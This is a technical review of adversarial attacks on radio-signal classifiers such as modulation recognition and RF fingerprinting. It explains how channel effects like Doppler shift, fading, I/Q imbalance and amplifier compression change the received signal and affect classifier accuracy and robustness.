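# Adversarial robustness of radio machine-learning models over real channels: Doppler shift, fading, hardware distortion and certified defences

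## Radio classifiers and how an attacker reaches them

Radio machine learning uses trained models, mostly neural networks, to draw conclusions from received radio signals. An ordinary receiver is set up for a known kind of signal and recovers the message in it. A radio classifier instead assigns the signal to one of a fixed set of classes, which may be types of transmission, individual devices, or human activities that disturbed the signal in transit.

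The most studied task is modulation classification. Modulation is the scheme by which a transmitter turns data into changes of a radio wave. For example, QPSK sends two bits at a time by choosing one of four phases, and 16-QAM sends four bits at a time by choosing one of sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short stretch of signal. Regulators can use it to police the spectrum, and O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, also mention dynamic spectrum access, in which radios look for frequencies that nobody nearby is using. Rajendran, Meert and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Distributed Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors*, designed classifiers for Electrosense, a crowd-sourced network of low-cost sensors, where they could help pick out suspicious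 transmissions. Eavesdroppers also use modulation classifiers, because knowing the modulation is a step towards extracting the message. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, count signals intelligence among the obvious applications.

Radio-frequency (RF) fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters, for example to verify a device's identity on a network. Each radio has slightly different manufacturing faults, which affect every signal it sends. Genesys Lab's *MATLAB Simulated Datasets for Channel-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* imitate this by giving each virtual radio its own amplitude and phase imbalances. Receivers have such faults too, so a transmitter's fingerprint can look different through another receiver. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying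 Channels* (2026) addresses this problem.

In Wi-Fi sensing, a person who walks or falls changes the paths by which a Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver, and a model infers the activity from those changes. This is useful for presence detectors and fall alarms. The model gets its information from the channel (everything that happens to the signal between the two antennas), which is a nuisance for the other two tasks.

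### Signals as numbers

A digital receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second and records each measurement as a pair of numbers called an I/Q sample: the in-phase part I = A cos φ and the quadrature part Q = A sin φ, where A is the amplitude and φ the phase. Engineers write each sample as a complex number, I + jQ, because scaling its amplitude and shifting its phase then takes a single multiplication. For example, multiplying a sample by 0.5j halves its amplitude and turns its phase by 90 degrees, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5). The simplest radio channels only multiply the signal by a complex number in this way.

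Classifiers usually work on a short window of samples. A window of 128 samples holds 128 I values and 128 Q values, so the network receives 256 real numbers, or one point in a 256-dimensional space. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) assumes a rate of one million samples a second, at which such a window lasts 128 microseconds. Each window in its data contains between 8 and 16 symbols, where a symbol is one choice of phase or amplitude by the transmitter, so the classifier has little information to work with.

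The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise, and radio engineers quote it in decibels (dB). A power ratio R equals 10 log₁₀ R decibels, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 0 dB means equal power, and −20 dB is one hundredth. Conversely, x dB is a power ratio of 10^(x/10), so at an SNR of 18 dB the signal has 10^1.8, or about 63, times the power of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a signal 20 dB weaker than another has a hundredth of its power but a tenth of its amplitude.

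### The benchmark and the network

Much of the research on attacks uses one public dataset, RML2016.10a. It contains 220,000 windows of 128 samples, with 1,000 windows for each of 11 modulation types at each of 20 noise levels, labelled from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Eight of the types are digital and three are analog. O'Shea and West synthesised all the windows with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for building radios in software. They used the works of Shakespeare as the digital message and a podcast as the analog one.

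The usual target is VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network from O'Shea and colleagues. Its first two layers slide short filters along the window, with 256 filters in the first layer and 80 in the second. A fully connected layer of 256 units follows, then an output layer with one score per modulation type. O'Shea and colleagues hoped the filters would learn to work like the matched filters of a conventional receiver, which respond most strongly to a known pulse shape. They reported 87.4% accuracy across all noise levels, but on an earlier dataset. When O'Shea and West later released RML2016.10a, they noted that nobody had yet tuned the network on it, so the 87.4% figure should not be used as a baseline for the new dataset.

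Accuracy on this benchmark depends on the noise level, so any single figure should be given with its noise range. At −20 dB, the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal, and a classifier can do little better than guessing, which is right about 9% of the time with eleven types. Rajendran and colleagues averaged about 90% with a recurrent network, counting only windows at 0 dB and above. Accuracy probably also has a ceiling below 100%. In the earlier dataset, O'Shea and colleagues found that some 8PSK windows happen to contain only phases that QPSK also uses, and that two of the analog types look the same whenever the speaker pauses.

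In papers on attacks, "clean" accuracy on RML2016.10a means accuracy without an attacker, but the signals are already distorted. O'Shea and West passed every signal through a simulated channel before cutting it into windows. The simulation lets the carrier frequency and the sampling clock drift, adds fading (changes of gain and phase that arise mostly because copies of the signal arrive by several paths), and then adds noise. The simulated channel is mild. Its maximum Doppler shift, the change of frequency caused by motion, is 1 Hz, so motion hardly alters the channel within a window that lasts less than a millisecond. A classifier with high clean accuracy has therefore been tested on some distortion, but only of the kinds and strengths in the simulation.

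DeepSig, the company that distributes the dataset, now offers its old collections for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to record real data for new work. Two classifier papers from the second half of 2026, *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026), still use the dataset for evaluation.

### Adversarial perturbations

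An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker designs and adds to a legitimate one to make a classifier err. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, define it as the shortest vector r for which the classifier's label for x + r differs from its label for x. They stress that white noise spreads its power at random over all 256 dimensions, whereas the perturbation puts its power into a direction to which the network is sensitive. A conventional jammer, which transmits noise, therefore needs far more power for the same effect.

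Which perturbation is "shortest" depends on how length is measured. The natural measure for radio is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all 256 numbers. Its square is the perturbation's energy within the window, which matters because an attacker's amplifier must supply that energy and a monitoring receiver might notice it.

If a window has a total energy of 1, a perturbation 20 dB weaker has energy 0.01 and hence an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. On a window with energy 0.1, a perturbation of the same norm would be a far stronger attack, only 10 dB weaker than the window. Readers therefore cannot convert a norm to relative power unless they know how the experimenters scaled their windows. O'Shea and West describe scaling each stored window to unit energy. The stored window includes noise, so the signal's share of that energy shrinks as the SNR falls. At an SNR of 0 dB, the signal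 has about half the energy, and a perturbation of norm 0.1 is only about 17 dB weaker than the signal.

Papers also differ in what they compare the perturbation with. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) uses the signal, and recommends a perturbation 20 dB weaker than the signal for benchmarks because accuracy already falls significantly while the perturbation stays hard to detect. Sadeghi and Larsson also use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation relative to that of the noise, and call a perturbation nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB. In decibels, the PNR equals the perturbation-to-signal ratio plus the SNR. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal has a PNR of −10 dB, or a tenth of the noise power. At an SNR of 30 dB, the same perturbation has a PNR of +10 dB, or ten times the noise power.

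Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. To find a harmful perturbation, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves each of the input's 256 numbers up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss L. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the perturbation exceeds the permitted size, reduces it to that size before the next step. Flowers and colleagues used FGSM, and *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes PGD among its attacks.

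An FGSM perturbation changes each of the 256 numbers in a 128-sample window (two per sample) by ε, so its ℓ2 norm is always √(256ε²) = 16ε. It puts equal power into every sample. Sadeghi and Larsson instead scale the gradient, which concentrates power on the samples that most affect the network's output, and then search for the smallest scaling that still changes the classification. All these calculations need the gradient and so, in their basic form, full knowledge of the network (a "white-box" attack). An attacker without that knowledge can design the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target.

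### The path from the attacker to the classifier

In image recognition an attacker usually edits the file that the classifier will read. Radio offers no such convenience, since an attacker outside the receiver can only transmit and whatever he transmits must cross a channel of its own. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, describe what arrives with an equation that, in slightly simplified notation, reads

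r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

Here x is the list of samples that the legitimate transmitter sends, and δ is the perturbation that the attacker sends. The matrix Hₜ is the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, and Hₐ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. The receiver's noise is n, and r is the window that the classifier receives. Kim and colleagues use diagonal matrices, which multiply each sample by its own complex number and so change its amplitude and phase. Modelling echoes that spill from one sample into later ones would require entries off the diagonal. A matrix cannot represent the distortion in an overdriven amplifier, because that distortion depends on the strength of the signal.

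The perturbation reaches the classifier as Hₐδ, but the attacker controls only δ. Kim and colleagues limit the transmitted energy, ‖δ‖₂², while the received energy is ‖Hₐδ‖₂². The channel in the earlier example multiplies every sample by 0.5j, so the perturbation arrives with a quarter of its energy (about 6 dB less) and with every sample rotated by 90 degrees. A stronger amplifier makes up for the lost energy but doesn't correct the rotation, which may turn the perturbation in a direction that has little effect on the network's output. To correct the rotation, the attacker has to know something about Hₐ and design δ accordingly, which is called a channel-aware attack.

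How much of this applies depends on where the perturbation enters. Flowers and colleagues distinguish three places:

| Where the attacker adds δ | Name in Flowers and colleagues | What the classifier receives | Channel that δ crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the classifier's input | direct access | Hₜx + n + δ | none |
| At the legitimate transmitter | self protect | Hₜ(x + δ) + n | Hₜ, together with the signal |
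| At a separate radio | cover | Hₜx + Hₐδ + n | Hₐ, the attacker's own |

Direct access assumes that the attacker has already broken into the receiver's signal processing, and someone who has done that may have simpler ways to cause harm. It is useful as a worst case because nothing weakens the perturbation or rotates its phase. Most digital experiments test direct access, including some that describe a different attack. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but they add the perturbation directly to the stored window of samples, so Flowers and colleagues class the attack as direct access.

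In the self-protect case, the "attacker" is the legitimate transmitter, which perturbs its own signal to keep an eavesdropper's classifier from recognizing it. The perturbation and the signal leave the same antenna perfectly synchronized and cross the same channel, so the intended receiver gets the perturbation too. Flowers and colleagues also measure the bit error rate, the share of bits that this receiver decodes wrongly, because a perturbation that ruins the message is of limited use.

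An attack from a separate radio is the hardest to carry out. The perturbation travels through a different channel from the legitimate signal, and the attacker does not normally know when a window begins, so the perturbation has to work at any time shift. Kim and colleagues model the separate channel but assume perfect timing, which makes their attacker stronger than a real one would usually be. If there are several receivers, the perturbation also reaches each one through a different Hₐ.

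The equation separates two questions. The first is whether the classifier still labels Hₜx + n correctly when the channel differs from those it trained on. This involves no attacker and depends on the training data and on how much information the channel has destroyed. The second is whether an attacker can change the label by adding Hₐδ. The attack of Kim and colleagues concerns the second question. It succeeds when the perturbation changes the label, regardless of the true modulation. Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, likewise proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

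Accuracy measured under attack does not separate the errors an attacker caused from those the classifier would have made anyway. An accuracy of 60% may come from a classifier that was right 90% of the time until an attacker overturned a third of its correct answers, or from one that the channel had already reduced to 60% and the attack did not affect. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every signal "QPSK" is immune to attack but wrong ten times out of eleven on RML2016.10a.

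## What Doppler shift, fading and hardware distortion do to a signal

Physics determines much of what the channel matrices Hₜ and Hₐ contain in the reception equation, r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n, regardless of the classifier. Some physical effects cannot be represented by any matrix.

*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptivity, where a receiver measures a disturbance and adjusts to it, from robustness, where a fixed design tolerates it. Conventional receivers mostly adapt, by comparing known symbols, called pilots, with what arrived and removing the difference. A modulation classifier often has to work before this correction, because a receiver that does not yet know the modulation is unlikely to know the pilots either. The classifier therefore receives signals with distortions that a conventional receiver would have removed before demodulation.

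### Doppler shift and frequency offset

When a transmitter and a receiver approach each other at speed v, wave crests arrive more often and the received frequency rises above the carrier frequency f_c by

f_d = v f_c / c

where c is the speed of light. If they move apart, the frequency falls by the same amount. *Federated Self-Supervised Modulation Classification under Non-IID and Imbalanced Data* (2025) derives this as an approximation for speeds far below c, which covers every vehicle and satellite. For a car at 30 m/s and a carrier of 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the shift is 30 × (2.4 × 10⁹) / (3 × 10⁸) = 240 Hz.

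The Doppler shift appears in the I/Q samples as a steady phase rotation. The channel multiplies sample number n by e^{j2πνn}, where ν is the frequency offset in cycles per sample, or f_d divided by the sampling rate. At one million samples a second, the car's ν is 0.00024, so the phase turns by 0.031 of a cycle, about 11 degrees, over a window of 128 samples. This hardly disturbs QPSK, whose phases are 90 degrees apart, or 8PSK, whose phases are 45 degrees apart. Mismatched oscillators cause the same kind of rotation, and it can easily be larger. An oscillator error of one part in a million at 2.4 GHz is 2,400 Hz, which turns the phase by 111 degrees over the same window.

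Dong and Akan (2026), in *Fisher Information Limits of Satellite RF Fingerprint Identifiability for Authentication*, cite Doppler shifts of up to ±36 kHz for satellites in low Earth orbit. At one million samples a second, the maximum shift turns the phase through 4.6 cycles per window. The Iridium satellites in their study send only 25,000 symbols a second, so the same shift turns the phase through almost one and a half cycles between one symbol and the next.

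The rotation leaves the amplitude of every sample unchanged. A network that recognizes 16-QAM by its three amplitude levels should therefore still work, but one that recognizes QPSK by four fixed phase directions will not, because a large enough offset smears the four points into a ring. Networks that work on the spectrum have a related problem, because the shift slides the whole spectrum sideways (Bagchi and Hutchenson, 2025, *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification*). A 128-sample window at one million samples a second has frequency bins 7.8 kHz wide, so the satellite's shift moves the spectrum by 4.6 bins and the car's by 0.03. Unless the shift is a whole number of bins, energy also leaks between neighbouring bins, which changes the shape of the spectrum. In Bagchi and Hutchenson's simulations, an ordinary convolutional network lost nearly all its accuracy on some signal types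 after random shifts.

A receiver that has estimated ν can undo the rotation by multiplying each sample by e^{−j2πνn}, and Dong and Akan assume that it does this before looking for a fingerprint. In practice an error remains. *Deep-OFDM* (2025) points out that pilots cannot track a fast-changing channel perfectly. It also points out that a square QAM constellation looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the receiver cannot tell from the data symbols which of four orientations is right. A demodulator that picks the wrong orientation would output the wrong bits, but a modulation classifier needs only the modulation type and could ignore the ambiguity.

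An offset in the receiver's own oscillator rotates the signal and the perturbation equally, but Doppler shift rotates them differently because each transmitter has its own speed relative to the receiver. If the receiver corrects for the legitimate signal's offset, the perturbation keeps the difference between the two offsets. When that difference is 240 Hz, a perturbation with equal power in every sample, such as FGSM produces, still arrives with more than 99% overlap with what the attacker designed. At 36 kHz, the overlap averages out to almost nothing. An attacker who knows the difference can rotate δ the opposite way in advance, since the factors e^{j2πνn} lie on the diagonal of Hₐ.

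### Fading

The textbook chapter *The wireless channel* shows that the response to a weighted sum of transmitted waves is the weighted sum of the separate responses, even with many reflectors and with motion. This linearity is why Hₜx and Hₐδ can be separate terms in the reception equation.

Suppose a reflected copy of the signal reaches the receiver with 0.8 times the amplitude of the direct wave. The combined amplitude is 1.8 times that of the direct wave where their crests align and 0.2 times where crests meet troughs, so the received power varies by a factor of 81, or about 19 dB. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm, and a receiver driving away from the transmitter towards a reflecting wall passes from the strongest signal to the weakest in a quarter of a wavelength, about 3 cm. At 30 m/s this takes about a millisecond.

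The coherence time is roughly how long a channel stays the same. *The wireless channel* gives it as T_c = 1/(4D_s), where D_s is the Doppler spread. This is the difference between the largest and smallest Doppler shifts among the paths. In the example, the direct wave has a shift of −240 Hz and the reflected wave +240 Hz, so D_s is 480 Hz and T_c is about 0.5 ms, or four windows. The formula is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and according to the chapter many engineers replace the 4 with a 1. RML2016.10a has a maximum Doppler shift of 1 Hz, so its coherence time by this formula is at least 125 ms, or about a thousand windows. *MATLAB-Simulated Dataset for Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Fading Channels* (2025) sets the maximum at 100 Hz, which gives 1.25 ms.

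If the delays between the paths are much shorter than a symbol, the copies merge into one complex gain that multiplies every sample. This effect, called flat fading, changes the size and orientation of the constellation, the pattern of points that a modulation scheme uses. Scaling each window to unit energy corrects the size but not the drop in signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and no later processing recovers the information lost to noise. In the trough of the example, the amplitude of 0.2 lowers the SNR from 10 dB to −4 dB.

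Two statistical models of the gain are common in the literature. Rayleigh fading assumes many reflected paths, none of them dominant, so the real and imaginary parts of the gain are independent Gaussian variables. The received power is then below a tenth of its average about 10% of the time, and below a hundredth about 1% of the time. Rician fading adds a strong direct path, and its K-factor is the energy in that path divided by the energy in all the scattered ones. The MATLAB dataset uses K = 6, which puts six sevenths of the energy in the direct path. Dong and Akan give a K-factor of 10 to 20 dB for satellites, which is a ratio of 10 to 100. *The wireless channel* calls such models "quite poor" and useful only as order-of-magnitude guides, because real channels differ so much from each other. A classifier that copes with simulated Rayleigh fading may therefore still fail on a particular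 real channel.

Longer delays cause intersymbol interference, which is worse than a change in gain because the end of one symbol overlaps the start of the next. Suppose a QPSK signal carries one million symbols a second, each ±1 ± j, and an echo with half the amplitude and the same phase travels 300 m further than the direct wave. The echo arrives one symbol late, so each received I value is ±1 from the current symbol plus ±0.5 from the previous one, which gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The same is true of Q, so the received signal has sixteen evenly spaced points, the same constellation as 16-QAM.

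A network that has learned to count clusters will label this signal 16-QAM, even without an attacker or noise. Only the order of the points still distinguishes it from true 16-QAM. With random data, any 16-QAM point can follow any other, but in the echoed QPSK only four points can follow a given point. A window of 8 to 16 symbols contains few transitions from which a network could detect this difference.

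Whether an echo causes this trouble depends on the signal's bandwidth as well as the surroundings. *The wireless channel* gives the coherence bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the gain stays about the same, as 1/(2T_d), where T_d is the delay between the first and last significant paths. A delay of one microsecond gives 500 kHz. Such a channel would be flat across Iridium's 35 kHz signal, but a signal several megahertz wide would lose some frequencies and keep others.

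A conventional receiver estimates the channel from pilots and filters out its effects, which is called equalization. *Achieving Robust Channel Estimation Neural Networks on Doppler effects* (2026) uses a neural network for the estimate, with a simulated channel in which each path has its own delay, gain and Doppler shift. Equalization cannot recover a frequency that the paths have nearly cancelled, because it amplifies the noise there as much as the signal. In Wi-Fi sensing, equalization would remove the channel changes that reveal a moving person.

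Equalization also corrects only the legitimate transmitter's channel, Hₜ. It turns Hₜx back into x, but it turns the received perturbation, Hₐδ, into Hₜ⁻¹Hₐδ. If the legitimate signal fades to an amplitude of 0.2, the equalizer multiplies everything by 5, which makes the perturbation 14 dB stronger. A deep fade on the legitimate link therefore helps an attacker whose own path is clear, while a fade on the attacker's path weakens the perturbation in the same proportion.

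### Distortion in the radio hardware

The signal model in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* includes fading, frequency offset, a constant phase offset and errors in sampling time. It omits imperfections in the transmitter's and receiver's electronics, though every real transmission passes through both.

I/Q imbalance arises because the hardware handles I and Q in separate branches that never match exactly. If the Q branch has 5% too much gain, a square constellation becomes a slightly tall rectangle. Dong and Akan write the general effect as K₁x + K₂x*, where x* is x with the sign of its Q part reversed. The x* term is a mirror image of the signal's spectrum. In the 5% example, K₁ is 1.025 and K₂ is −0.025, so the image is 32 dB weaker than the signal. *Performance Analysis of I/Q Imbalance with Hardware Impairments over Fox's H-Fading Channels*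 (2021) gives 30 to 40 dB as the typical difference, with gain mismatches of 0.2 to 0.6 dB and phase mismatches of 1 to 5 degrees.

Distortion this small should matter only to a network that relies on fine details of the constellation's shape. A receiver can also reduce the distortion it adds. *On the CRLB for Blind Receiver I/Q Imbalance Estimation in OFDM Systems* (2026) describes how the receiver estimates the ratio α = K₂/K₁* and computes r − αr*, which cancels the image except for the error in the estimate. *Baseband and RF Hardware Impairments in Full-Duplex Wireless Systems* (2014) measured a laboratory radio and found that its built-in compensation weakened the image by about 20 dB.

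I/Q imbalance at the receiver affects the signal and the perturbation in the same way, and their contributions still add, because changing the sign of the Q part of a sum is the same as changing it in each term. However, Hₜ and Hₐ have to become matrices that act on the window's 256 real numbers instead of its 128 complex ones, because multiplying by a complex number can rotate and scale a sample but cannot stretch one axis alone.

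Phase noise is the random wandering of an oscillator's phase. *Gain Before Tracking* (2026) models it as a random walk in which each sample adds a Gaussian step with variance 2πΔf/f_s, where f_s is the sampling rate and Δf is the oscillator's linewidth, a measure of its quality. With the paper's linewidth of 100 Hz and one million samples a second, a typical step is 1.4 degrees. Over 128 samples the steps accumulate to about 16 degrees, more than the car's Doppler shift causes. Both effects blur the same phase features. A receiver can remove a Doppler shift by correcting for a single number, but it has to track phase noise continually. Noise in the receiver's oscillator rotates the signal and the perturbation together, while noise in a transmitter's oscillator affects only what that transmitter sends.

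Quantization is the rounding of each measurement to one of a fixed number of levels. Each extra bit in the converter lowers the rounding error by about 6 dB. Rounding permanently erases detail finer than the gap between levels. A strong interfering signal leaves less of the converter's range for the wanted signal. *Open-source End-to-End Digital Beamforming System Modeling* (2025) gives the resulting loss as 10 log₁₀(1 + 1/SIR) dB, where SIR is the ratio of signal power to interference power. An interferer with a hundred times the signal's power causes a loss of 20 dB, or more than three bits. An adversarial perturbation 20 dB below the signal causes a loss of only 0.04 dB, so it passes through a converter of ordinary resolution almost unchanged.

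### Amplifier compression

A power amplifier has a maximum output, and as the input approaches that limit the gain falls. A common description is the Rapp model, which turns an input amplitude A into

g(A) = A / [1 + (A/A_sat)^{2p}]^{1/(2p)}

where A_sat is the saturation amplitude and the smoothness p sets how abruptly the limit takes hold. *Measurement-Based Validation of Z3RO Precoder to Prevent Nonlinear Amplifier Distortion* (2022) uses this form with p = 2 and leaves the phase alone. According to *Waveforms for the Massive MIMO Downlink* (2015), p = 2 approximates a typical solid-state amplifier of moderate cost. With large p the curve approaches a hard limit, as *Companding and Predistortion Techniques for Improved Efficiency and Performance in SWIPT* (2023) notes.

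The sixteen points of 16-QAM lie at three distances from the centre. If the transmitter drives the amplifier so that the outermost points sit at A_sat, the model with p = 2 gives the following, with amplitudes as multiples of A_sat:

| Points | Amplitude before | Gain | Amplitude after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 innermost | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.332 |
| 8 in between | 0.745 | 0.935 | 0.697 |
| 4 outermost | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

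The amplitude of the outermost points falls by 16% and that of the innermost by 0.3%, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 2.5. The corners of the square also move inward more than the points along its edges, which rounds the constellation's outline. If a network has learned the spacing of the amplitude levels or the square grid, the distorted signal no longer matches what it learned. QPSK and 8PSK are affected much less, because all their points have the same amplitude and shrink by the same factor.

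Engineers avoid most of this by running the amplifier below its limit, which makes it less efficient. The margin, called back-off, is the ratio of the saturation amplitude to the signal's root-mean-square amplitude, and it is 2.6 dB in the example. For one waveform, *Gain Before Tracking* computed an error of 14% of the signal's amplitude at a back-off of 3 dB, above the 12.5% limit that the paper cites for 16-QAM uplinks. The error fell to 9.1% at 5 dB and 3.9% at 8 dB. Satellites may have less margin. *Physics-Driven Framework for QoS-Constrained Satellite System with Non-Linear PA Distortion* (2026) assumes that their amplifiers run close to saturation, where they also distort the phase.

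The transmitter can compensate by applying the opposite distortion beforehand. A receiver that knows the curve could in principle invert it, but only after equalization, because multipath mixes samples that the amplifier compressed separately. Inversion also magnifies noise. At A_sat, where the slope of the curve is only 0.42, inversion makes a small amplitude error about 2.4 times as large.

Compression in the legitimate transmitter's amplifier doesn't affect a perturbation sent from a separate radio, but the attacker's own amplifier can compress it. An FGSM perturbation has the same amplitude in every sample, so under this model the amplifier only scales it. If a perturbation concentrates its power in a few samples, the amplifier flattens its peaks. In the self-protect case, x and δ pass through the same amplifier, so how it distorts each one depends on the other.

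### When the receiver compresses

Receivers also contain an amplifier near the antenna, which strong signals can overdrive. *Self-Interference Cancellation with Nonlinear Distortion Suppression for Full-Duplex Systems* (2013) notes the difference in position: nonlinearity at the transmitter affects the signal only, while nonlinearity at the receiver affects the signal and the channel together. With an attacker present, the reception equation becomes, roughly,

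r = g(Hₜx + Hₐδ + n)

where g acts on the amplitude of each sample and leaves its phase unchanged. *Learning-Based Signal Recovery in Nonlinear Systems with Spectrally Separated Interference* (2026) uses a model of this kind for a receiver with a strong interferer in a neighbouring band. The sum is now inside the function, and g(a + b) is not g(a) + g(b).

With the same Rapp curve and A_sat = 1, a perturbation of 0.1 in phase with the signal raises the output by 0.097, almost its full size, on an innermost 16-QAM point (amplitude 0.333). On an outermost point (amplitude 1), it raises the output by 0.037, from 0.841 to 0.878. The same perturbation turned by 90 degrees moves that outermost point by 0.084. Its effect on the classifier's input therefore depends on the symbol it is added to and its phase relative to that symbol. An attacker who wants to predict this effect needs the receiver's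 curve and operating level as well as Hₐ, however accurate that matrix is.

Compression at the receiver can also help an attacker. *AI-Driven Demodulators for Nonlinear Receivers in Shared Spectrum with High-Power Blockers* (Mohammadi, AlQwider and colleagues, 2022) simulates a receiver that picks up two strong signals at neighbouring frequencies f₁ and f₂. The receiver's nonlinearity creates a new signal at 2f₁ − f₂, which can fall exactly on the frequency it is meant to receive. A digital filter removes the two strong signals but not the new one. In principle, an attacker could use this effect to put energy into a classifier's band without transmitting there. The simulated interference, however, was ordinary random data at 70 dB above the noise. A small neural network trained on the receiver's distortion removed nearly all of it when the distortion was strong, but did little better than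 a conventional receiver when it was moderate.

### Distortion as a fingerprint

RF fingerprinting needs some of the distortion that hinders the other tasks. Hilton, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Microwave Tag Classification Using RF Fingerprinting and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two simulated amplifiers of the same design whose coefficients vary at random by 5%. The two produce visibly different corner points in 16-QAM. The difference is too small to disturb demodulation, but it persists because it comes from the physics of the device. A difference in overall gain would not work as a fingerprint, because a change in distance also makes the received signal stronger or weaker.

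A fingerprinting receiver therefore has to remove the channel's effects and keep the hardware's, which are hard to separate. In *Transmitter Identification via Volterra Series Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025), features from a nonlinear model of the transmitter formed distinct groups on clean signals. They appeared completely mixed once the data included multipath and Doppler shift, but a neural network could still separate most of them. Some corrections also remove hardware effects that help identify the transmitter. Removing the frequency offset removes the transmitter's oscillator error along with the Doppler shift, and a receiver that estimates I/Q imbalance from the received signal alone may cancel part of the transmitter's imbalance along with its own.

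The modulation also limits what a fingerprint can contain. BPSK uses only the values +1 and −1, so x* equals x, and K₁x + K₂x* is x times a constant, which looks the same as a channel gain. Dong and Akan prove that a receiver cannot recover the I/Q imbalance from such a signal, and suggest that this is why an earlier system did barely better than chance on Orbcomm satellites, which use a binary modulation. On 24 Iridium satellites, whose modulation has four phases, they found that amplifier distortion distinguished the transmitters far better than I/Q imbalance did. However, their formula applies the amplifier to symbols of equal amplitude, and compression would scale all of these by the same factor, much as the channel does. The useful differences may instead come from the transitions between symbols, where the amplitude of a filtered signal varies.

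## Accuracy under changed channels with no attacker

An experimenter can measure how much an impairment reduces accuracy by training a classifier, freezing it, and changing only the signals it receives. Han, Cui and Li (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification*, did this with HisarMod2019.1, a dataset of 26 modulation types at 20 noise levels, in windows of 1,024 samples. Their system has a main classifier, several auxiliary ones, and rules that decide when an auxiliary answer should replace the main one. They fixed all of these before running the system under 11 conditions, including a control with no added impairment. Frequency offsets are in cycles per sample.

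| Condition | Main classifier | Gain from the rules (points) | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added impairment | 77.9% | 2.1 | 80.0% |
| Frequency offset, +0.001 and −0.001 | graph only | 2.2 and 2.3 | graph only |
| Frequency offset, +0.003 and −0.003 | about 61% | over 8.2 | about 69% |
| I/Q imbalance, mild and severe, each with both signs | graph only | 1.9 to 2.2 | graph only |
| Rician fading | 59.5% | 2.7 | 62.3% |
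| Rayleigh fading | 44.5% | 2.1 | 46.6% |

For the smaller offsets and for I/Q imbalance, Han and colleagues plot the accuracies but give numbers only for the gains. For fading, they state the accuracy with the rules, and subtracting the gain from it yields the main classifier's accuracy.

Rayleigh fading lowered accuracy the most, by 33 points. Rician fading lowered the main classifier's accuracy by 18 points, and the larger frequency offsets lowered it by about 17. This ranking holds only for the strengths that Han and colleagues chose, and they give the exact settings for fading and I/Q imbalance only in their published code. The offsets are easier to judge. At one million samples a second and a 2.4 GHz carrier, an oscillator error of 1.25 parts in a million is enough to cause the larger ones, and ordinary hardware can be that far off. The phase then turns through three full cycles over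 1,024 samples, but would turn through less than half a cycle over the 128 samples of an RML2016.10a window.

The rules recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the larger offsets, so some of the auxiliary classifiers must still have given correct answers. Several of them use summary statistics of the signal, and rotation does not change some of these, such as the distribution of amplitudes. Under Rayleigh fading, the rules improved accuracy no more than they did on the control. Han and colleagues caution that the large gain was partly due to the number of errors available to correct, and they do not claim that the system would withstand real channels.

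The control's 77.9% accuracy is an average over all 20 noise levels, and the stored windows already contain that noise. If Han and colleagues applied the fading to these windows, it scaled the signal and the noise together, so the drop in accuracy came mostly from echoes or from changes within a window rather than from a lower SNR. All the figures come from a single set of trained networks, so they don't show how much the drops would vary after retraining.

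### Mismatch and lost information

A frozen classifier can fail on an impaired signal for two quite different reasons. The impairment may have destroyed the information that distinguishes the classes, or the information may still be there in a form that the network never learned to use. To tell these apart, one needs a second classifier that has trained on the impaired signals. Let a(A→B) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on channel A and tested on channel B. The loss from moving a frozen classifier from A to B is then

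a(A→A) − a(A→B) = [a(A→A) − a(B→B)] + [a(B→B) − a(A→B)]

The first bracket is how much harder channel B is for a network trained on it. The second is the accuracy lost to the mismatch between training and test channels, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Training lowers the average loss over the training signals, so it controls the network's outputs only for signals that resemble them. The network may learn any rule that works on those signals. For example, a network trained without echoes may learn to tell QPSK from 16-QAM by counting clusters, and a single echo can make that rule fail.

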